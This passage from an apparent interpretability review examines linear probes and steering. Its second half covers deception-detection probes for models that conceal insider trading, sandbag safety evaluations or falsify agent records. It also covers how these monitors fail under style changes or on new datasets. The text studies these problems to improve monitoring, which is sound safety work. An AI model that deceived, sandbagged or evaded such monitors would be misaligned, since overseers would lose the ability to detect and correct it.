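Here c is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the others, and every average weights each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors, in order, capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the push affects the output. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when P is one half and 0.01 when P is one in ten thousand, so a concept that hardly fits the context is hard to promote however the model is pushed. Alignment is whether the push favours the concept's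 tokens over the others.

They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity than probe weights of the same length, while probe weights had 38 per cent more than random directions. Most directions hardly affect the output. The effective number that did was typically between 23 and 47, about 1 per cent of the dimensions. A probe can put much of its weight in the other 99 per cent without losing accuracy. When they added mean differences to ordinary web text, the effect was 84 per cent smaller where capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller where responsiveness was low. Where alignment was low, adding the mean difference could make the concept less likely.

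The best direction also varied with the context. Shafran and Geva calculated the most effective small push for the same concept in different texts, and the cosines between these directions were below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction taken from another text kept less than 10 per cent of its alignment in early layers and at most 40 per cent in later ones. Because the vectors r differ from one text to the next, it is hard to identify a single direction that a model uses for a concept. The method depends on a list of words that express the concept, so it can't easily be applied to a state that a model doesn't put into words.

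Training probes with their weights restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity raised the median steering score by 17 per cent in Llama, 23 per cent in Mistral, 57 per cent in Qwen and 118 per cent in Gemma, but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that later layers ignore. The restriction is less impressive as a practical method, because the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which needs no training.

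### Deleting the direction a probe reads

The directions a probe reads can differ sharply from those the model uses, as Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) found in *When and How Long?*. They asked Gemma 2 2B how many days lie between two dates. A linear probe on an early layer explained 98 per cent of the variance in the day of the year, but deleting the directions it read lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by gradient descent on the model's output, to look for four directions whose deletion would lower accuracy most. Deleting those lowered accuracy from 42 per cent to 0, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. They found the same pattern in three other models.

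The first half of this result is weaker than it looks, because deleting a readout direction can leave most of a concept's effect in place. But Fadnavis and colleagues also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use, and that did no harm either. The model evidently didn't rely on the linearly readable date at that layer. It may have computed the date later from the words themselves.

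It is less clear what the four damaging directions contain. Deleting them raised the negative log probability of the correct answer by 69, which divides its probability by about 10³⁰. A model that had only lost the dates could still guess a number between 1 and 365, which would give a negative log probability of about 6. Deletion also sets the component along these directions to zero, so it removes whatever is constant across the questions as well as what varies with the dates. At that layer, the dictionary entries that best matched the subspace responded to forms of the verb "to be". The damage was fairly specific, averaging about 3 points on prompts unrelated to calendars, but the subspace might still mark the form of the question rather than hold information about duration. Patching the subspace between questions with different answers would be a better test.

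Fadnavis and colleagues put more emphasis on the angle between the two subspaces, which was 88 degrees. Two random planes in the model's 2,304 dimensions would be about 88.3 degrees apart, so they conclude that the probe is as far from the computation as a random plane would be. They acknowledge that a direction at right angles to the damaging subspace can still affect the output by another path. An earlier version of *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) also relied on an angle. It attributed models' poor fact-checking in languages other than English to a near right angle between the truth direction and the direction from which the model produces its answer. Measured directly, the angle was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, where the answers were better, so it can't explain the worse answers in other languages.

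Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into parts. The autoencoder had 16,384 dictionary entries and described the activations at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the entries once by how closely each decoder vector aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to the entry. The two lists shared only about 12 per cent of their top entries. Deleting 16 shared entries changed 13 per cent of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 per cent. Deleting entries that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and deleting random entries changed 1 per cent.

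The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the entries on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, shared entries changed 12.2 per cent of the answers and probe-only entries changed 8.5 per cent.

| What they deleted | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 entries that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
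| 16 shared entries | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 entries best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 entries to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random entries | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The top row also comes from the probe, but it takes into account how strongly each entry is active. If an entry lines up well with the probe but almost never fires, deleting it removes almost nothing. So the failure comes from judging importance by the weights alone.

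Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, more than deleting the 16 shared entries did, although the paper's title might suggest that the model ignored that direction. The effect is less surprising given that Tiwari and colleagues found the direction by regressing the activations on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated, which estimates the representation direction. They had rejected logistic regression because its most important dictionary entries depended on the penalty. The top 30 entries with no penalty and the top 30 with the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, as a share of all the entries in either list, although training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or above.

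It is harder to say what the deleted entries do. In a test with 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The model had originally answered "true" to 710 of the statements, so there were few "false" answers to change. Tiwari and colleagues regard the consistent direction of the changes as a sign of causal control, but a general push towards the word "false" would produce much the same result as removing a truth signal.

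### When a patch creates the effect it measures

Patching along a direction can be misleading, even though it should be safer than steering because it uses a value that a real input produced. The patch uses the same vector u to read the difference between two inputs and to write it, but reading and writing can require different vectors. In the cat example, a happy text without a cat has the activation (0.8, 0.6), and a neutral text without a cat has (0, 0). Patching from the first to the second along the "cat" representation direction, (1, 0), gives (0.8, 0). A later component that reads "cat" exactly would then read a cat strength of 0.8, though neither text mentions a cat. Reading the difference with b₁ and writing it along a₁ would correctly have changed nothing.

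*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the problem can arise even when the two inputs differ only in the concept. Its smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is x. The first value varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

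Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 2 to each of the first two hidden values, although the inputs differ along u only because of the first value. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet u leaves out the third value, which carries the signal in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The patch works because the first component of u picks up a difference that doesn't affect the output, and the second component adds it to a value that is normally inactive but does affect the output.

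They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model passes along a signal about which of the two names comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to it. They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the running sum between layers, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, 100 per cent means the model no longer preferred the right name, and anything higher means it preferred the wrong one.

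| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed (%) | Predictions flipped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole running sum | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| One direction in the running sum | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 127.5 | 63.1 |

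The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed those dimensions from the vector, most of the MLP patch's effect disappeared. The direction in the running sum kept nearly all of its effect, and they accept it as one the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a patch which flips 4.2 per cent of predictions has failed to find anything, so there is no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so a patch to one part that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The reply is more persuasive about a second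 experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The main technical objection is that the test also rejects good directions. In the small network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Wu and colleagues remove the part of it that the output ignores, patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and find only 20 per cent of the original effect. That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, patching from 5 into 1 gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes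 the loss.

This doesn't fix the test in the small network, because the misleading direction also passes it. The output there depends on a single weighted sum, (0, 2, 1)·h, so every direction that affects the output has the same remainder after rescaling. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

Wu and colleagues also argue that "illusion" is the wrong word, since real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore and a good method should be able to describe that variation. This is a fair point about geometry, but it doesn't show that the MLP carries the signal in normal runs. The first row of the table is the best evidence on that. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, whereas replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Replacing the single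 direction must have separated parts of the activation that normally offset each other, or else switched on a part that is normally inactive. In the running sum the two effects were much closer, though replacing the trained direction still had a somewhat larger effect than replacing everything, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent.

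## What probes support about deception and goals

A probe can flag a model's lies without showing where the model's deception is. Inferring that location from the probe's direction requires three claims: (1) the probe separates deceptive from honest responses in the test data; (2) the model has an internal state of deceiving, which arises when it sets out to mislead someone and helps produce the misleading answer; and (3) this state lies along the probe's readout direction. Researchers have good evidence for the first claim in many settings. They have much less evidence that a single internal state lies behind the cases they detect, and a probe's weights can't show where such a state would be.

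### Detecting deceptive responses

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two sets of training data. One contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other used contrasting instructions, a design that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

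The tests were more realistic and included cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.963 in an independent reproduction on the role-playing data, with 86.7 per cent of deceptive responses caught at the same false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

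A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million responses are deceptive. A probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The probe could still be useful if a slower, more careful check followed each alarm.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent. If the scores of both classes had been normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with this AUROC would have detected about 71 per cent at the stricter threshold. The real scores must have been distributed differently,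 perhaps because a few neutral turns scored very high.

### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what makes a deception probe work. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choice of factual statements and 2.7 per cent for layer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the choice of instructions explained 71.0 per cent. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

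| Probe | AUROC on the ten datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 0.689 on average |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on examples from the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The 0.797 figure is optimistic, because picking the best of many probes after seeing the results favours probes that scored well by luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe for the matching kind was among the best three in eight of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. Matching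 a probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but the matching probe is often not among the best.

The gap was widest on part of MASK, a benchmark in which models are asked what they believe and then pressured to say something else. The original probe scored 0.374 there, which is worse than guessing, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model departs from its assigned role, as the model did here by telling the truth.

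They also conclude that their probes detect an intention to deceive, because the instructions matter so much more than the facts. A simpler explanation is that both examples in a training pair contain the same statement, so the facts can't help the probe tell them apart, whereas the instructions define the label. New instructions change what the probe learns to detect, whether that is an intention, a role or a type of prompt. The probes succeed on responses that the model wrote itself, so they learned more than the wording of the instructions, but they didn't necessarily learn an intention.

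### When the correlations change

A probe can learn any cue that separates its training examples, including cues that go with deception only in those examples. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 when a response is deceptive and by 2 when its tone is theatrical. In training data where every deceptive response is theatrical and no honest one is, deceptive responses score 3 and honest ones score 0. In new data where every honest response is theatrical and no deceptive one is, deceptive responses score 1 and honest ones score 2. The probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0, even though deception affects the activations as before.

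Deception probes can score below chance when tested on a different dataset. The forum post *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* describes probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging in five models, with every AUROC below 0.3. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but a monitor's operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

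In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined the same kind of transfer more closely in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described the activations by their 100 largest principal components and looked for a small subset that would let a probe trained on role-playing also detect deception in other settings.

| What the role-playing probe could use | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
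| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model judged likely to transfer | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 or 14 components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The weights in the last row still came from role-playing alone, and labels from the new data only helped to choose the components, so a readout that worked on both kinds of data was already available. When Yoo and Skapars instead used the full role-playing probe's weights to choose, keeping the components it relied on most, the new probe transferred about as badly as the full one. They acknowledge that they did not delete any components while the model was running, so their results concern what a probe can read, not what the model uses.

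Changes in style can cause the same failure. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed under eight changes in style. Probes trained on several styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training.

The model did not change between the probe's failure and its repair. Its activations already supported a readout that worked across styles, but the first probe missed it because the training data did not favor it. When style varies independently of the label, the probe learns to cancel it as noise. More varied training data therefore improves detection by changing the probe's weights, which is a good reason not to treat either set of weights as the place where the model stores information about deception.

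### Whether the model has a state of deceiving

A probe can detect deception when the model it reads is not the one deceiving. The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of agents' actions, and the agent in the test records was a different model, Gemini. GLM's activations contained information about falsification in the record, which is valuable to an auditor, but GLM itself was not deceiving anyone.

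Training on contrasting instructions raises a similar doubt. The researchers supply the model's answer, so the model never decides to mislead anyone, and the probe may learn to recognise a request to play a deceptive character. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe often flagged harmless fiction, as we would expect if it detects pretending in general.

Evidence for an internal state should start with responses in which the model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. MASK helps identify these responses because it includes a separate question about the model's belief. Even then, the deceptive examples may share a feature such as social pressure, and the probe may detect that instead of deception. The user's disagreement was such a cue in Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, on which truth probes trained on definitions or facts did poorly.

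Researchers at Anthropic tried to remove one source of error by using lies that the models produced themselves in 12 settings. They then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. These detectors weren't limited to one weighted sum of an activation, so linear readouts can't be the only reason deception detectors transfer poorly. But as with truth probes, poor transfer could mean either that the models have no state common to different kinds of lie or that training failed to find it.

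If researchers removed the supposed state and the model stopped lying but kept its knowledge and other abilities, that would be stronger evidence that the state helped to produce the lies. The deletions that Tiwari and colleagues made with a truth probe don't provide this evidence, because a general push towards the word "false" could explain most of the changed answers.

### What a count of deception directions means

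In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported surprisingly many deception directions. They asked six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They then used linear probes on the last token's activation to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was close to chance for the smallest models, 70 to 80 per cent for most larger ones and above 90 per cent for the larger reasoning model.

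Boxo and colleagues used INLP to count the directions that encode deception. A new classifier fell to chance after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. They take this to mean that many directions encode deception, but INLP can need dozens of rounds to remove even a shift along a single line.

The counts are also hard to compare across models. Larger models' activations have more dimensions for each new classifier to use, and their probes also started from higher accuracy. The count measures how long repeated training can keep finding a usable readout.

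Boxo and colleagues are more cautious about the word "deception" than about the count. They acknowledge that asking a model for an incorrect argument may not produce true deception, because the behaviour depends heavily on the prompt and the models arguably lack the consistency needed to have intentions.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about geometry, since it found no statistically significant linear subspace for deception. It also rejects the idea of a single direction, partly because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. But the paper defines these dimensions as principal components, so the one-dimensional test used a direction chosen for its variance. A linear probe trained on the whole activation also reads just one direction, and it scored at least 0.998.

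A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an activation has 100 independent numbers, and deception raises the average of each by 0.4 standard deviations. Any one of them gives an AUROC of 0.61, and a test with few examples might not find it significant. Their sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4 × √100 = 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Deception still moves the activation along a single direction, (1, 1, …, 1). So a model can represent deception along one direction even when tests find no significant subspace among the principal components. The poor transfer between kinds of deception is a better reason to doubt that one direction covers them all.

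### Probing for goals and plans

The clearest intervention on a plan comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board at each layer. Linear probes were trained on these numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side, and whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move.

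Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. With random vectors of similar length, it took the long route in 28 to 34 per cent of cases and pushed a box along it in 4 to 31 per cent.

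This is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read, and it shows that a readout direction can sometimes work well for steering. Random vectors sometimes succeeded too, possibly because any strong disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it. Their results varied widely from one random probe to the next. The clearest result is for box-pushing at the last layer, where the trained vectors succeeded in 81 per cent of cases and the random ones in 4 per cent. This agent is also a favourable case for steering, because it plays only one game and the vectors have only 32 dimensions.

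In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for a language model's representation of the next step in a programming task. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and let it write code for each in turn. Using simpler tasks, they had already found 122 attention heads, the separate units within attention, whose outputs could transfer one task into a run about another. When they took the combined output of these heads three tokens before the code for a sub-task began and inserted it into a new run that asked what operation was under way, the model described the sub-task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted it into a program in another language, the model carried out the same sub-task in roughly nine cases out of ten.

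Preventing all of these 122 heads from reading the task hardly affected the model's performance, while doing the same to a larger set of 250 reduced it sharply. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the 250 heads read from the list of sub-tasks, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. They infer that the model keeps rereading the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token.

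Whether this counts as having a goal depends partly on the definition. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that some theories require an agent to hold a goal continuously, while others allow it to retrieve the goal when needed. For safety, it matters more that the model could reread every sub-task in the prompt, where a hidden objective would not appear. The researchers also applied their method to a model that became more generally misaligned after being trained to give risky financial advice. Its readouts often, but not always, matched the tone of the answer that followed, and this evidence consists of selected examples.

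Other attempts to change an agent's behaviour have been less successful. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. A small nonlinear probe identified what was in about 70 per cent of the squares, and its estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. But patching the probed tokens one layer at a time did not change the agent's actions. The actions changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action.

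Arghal and colleagues also found that 82.5 per cent of the agent's actions were optimal on the map decoded by the probe, compared with about 87 per cent on the true grid. The first figure therefore does not by itself show that the agent acts on the decoded map. They suggest that the decoded map scored lower because they had reduced the agent's vague sense of position to a single square. When they counted an action as optimal if it suited any of several likely positions, the share rose above 87 per cent, but a looser standard would raise it in any case. They leave open whether there is a causal link between the decoded map and the agent's actions.

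*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a larger difference between reading and steering. A nonlinear readout predicted how firmly an agent had settled on its next action with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from length alone. But steering towards a particular action succeeded in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. No direction was known to steer this model successfully, so the failure could be due to the steering method or the choice of direction.

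These studies provide less evidence for detection than the work on deception does. Each covers one narrow type of task, and none measures how often a goal detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use. The Sokoban interventions, however, are better causal evidence than any of the deception-detection scores. Neither the coding study nor the grid study used interventions to test whether a probe can find a goal that the prompt does not state, which is the case that matters most for claims about hidden objectives.

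### Standards for calling a state a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding motivates these criteria with explanations such as "the model called this sentence ungrammatical because it took 'waltzes' for a verb", which make sense only if something in the model can represent a part of speech and get it wrong.

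In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for a state that resembles belief, each of which can be met to a degree. Readings should be accurate where we expect the model to know the truth. They should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true and rewording makes no difference. They should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading works across subjects. The model should also use the state to decide what to say. Accuracy alone is a weak test because truth coincides with many other properties in any dataset, such as being easy to verify online. In their earlier work, probes classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the data included negations.

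The deception probe trained on contrasting instructions meets Harding's information criterion on the datasets where it detects deception. Its detection scores provide no evidence about whether the model uses this information, because they don't involve the later layers. For the same reason, they can't establish whether the model misrepresented its own answer in the Boeing example, where the probe classified a truthful answer as deceptive. If the model did, later layers should have treated the answer as deceptive. Otherwise, only the probe's classification was wrong. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to find out what the later layers do with the activation.

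Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements are for representations of belief, so they apply to deception only by analogy. The probe is accurate on some datasets, but rewording should not change its classifications, and similar probes in Gemma 3 failed when the style changed. Uniformity is also poor, with one probe's AUROC ranging from 0.374 to 0.984 across Natarajan and colleagues' datasets. By either standard, the probe is an informative readout on some data but has not been shown to read a representation of deception.

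These standards are open to dispute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which limits what a general theory can explain. For deception probes this relativity seems an advantage, because the evidence differs so much between tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could track each kind of lie differently, in which case no single probe could read all the resulting internal states.

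### Why the readout is the right vector for a monitor

Probes can still be useful monitors when their readout direction differs from the direction in which the model stores information. A monitor only has to predict, and the readout direction is trained for prediction. Replacing it with the mean difference to represent the stored information more faithfully could make detection worse, because the mean difference doesn't cancel noise.

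In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that might lead to significant harm. The probes generalised well to varied real-world data and performed about as well as language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes detect a property of the conversation, so their success doesn't depend on the model having a secret intention.

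The angle between the readout and the mean difference matters in practice when correlations change. In the earlier example with the activation (s + n, n), the readout (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly because subtracting the second number cancels the noise in the first. Suppose that in new data the second number varies just as much but is unrelated to the noise in the first. The concept still moves the activation in the same direction, but subtracting the second number now adds noise. The readout's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.69, below that of the mean difference, (1, 0), which stays at 0.76.

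This is a reason to test a monitor on data in which the likely cues are no longer correlated with deception. It is not a general argument for the mean difference, which would fail first if text length or another confound changed.

### What to report for each claim

A paper needs different evidence depending on which claim it makes.

| Claim | What a paper should report |
| --- | --- |
| The probe detects deception on given data | How the researchers labelled the examples; the share caught at a stated false-alarm rate, and the data used to set that rate; separate results for each kind of deception and for new styles; the score of a classifier that sees only the text |
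| The model has an internal state of deceiving | Evidence that the model knew the truth and wrote the deceptive answer itself; results on fiction, honest mistakes and truthful answers given under the same pressure; an intervention that changes deception without a general loss of ability |
| The state lies along the probe's direction | The readout and the mean difference from the same layer, and the angle between them; how much each changes when retrained on other examples; interventions along both, compared with random directions that change the activation by the same amount |

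Beating the classifier that uses only the text matters more for the claim that a probe detects an internal state than for the probe's use as a monitor. If the text alone reveals the deception, the probe may have detected only what an outside reader could have noticed. A probe that doesn't beat the classifier can still be worth using as a monitor because it takes little compute.

Successfully steering a model along a probe's direction is not enough to show where the model stores information about deception, because deception may normally move the activation along a different direction. Patching activations between a deceptive and an honest answer to the same question, with the same pressure in both prompts, would keep the change closer to values the model produces on its own. Researchers would then need to repeat the test on a kind of deception they did not use to choose the direction.
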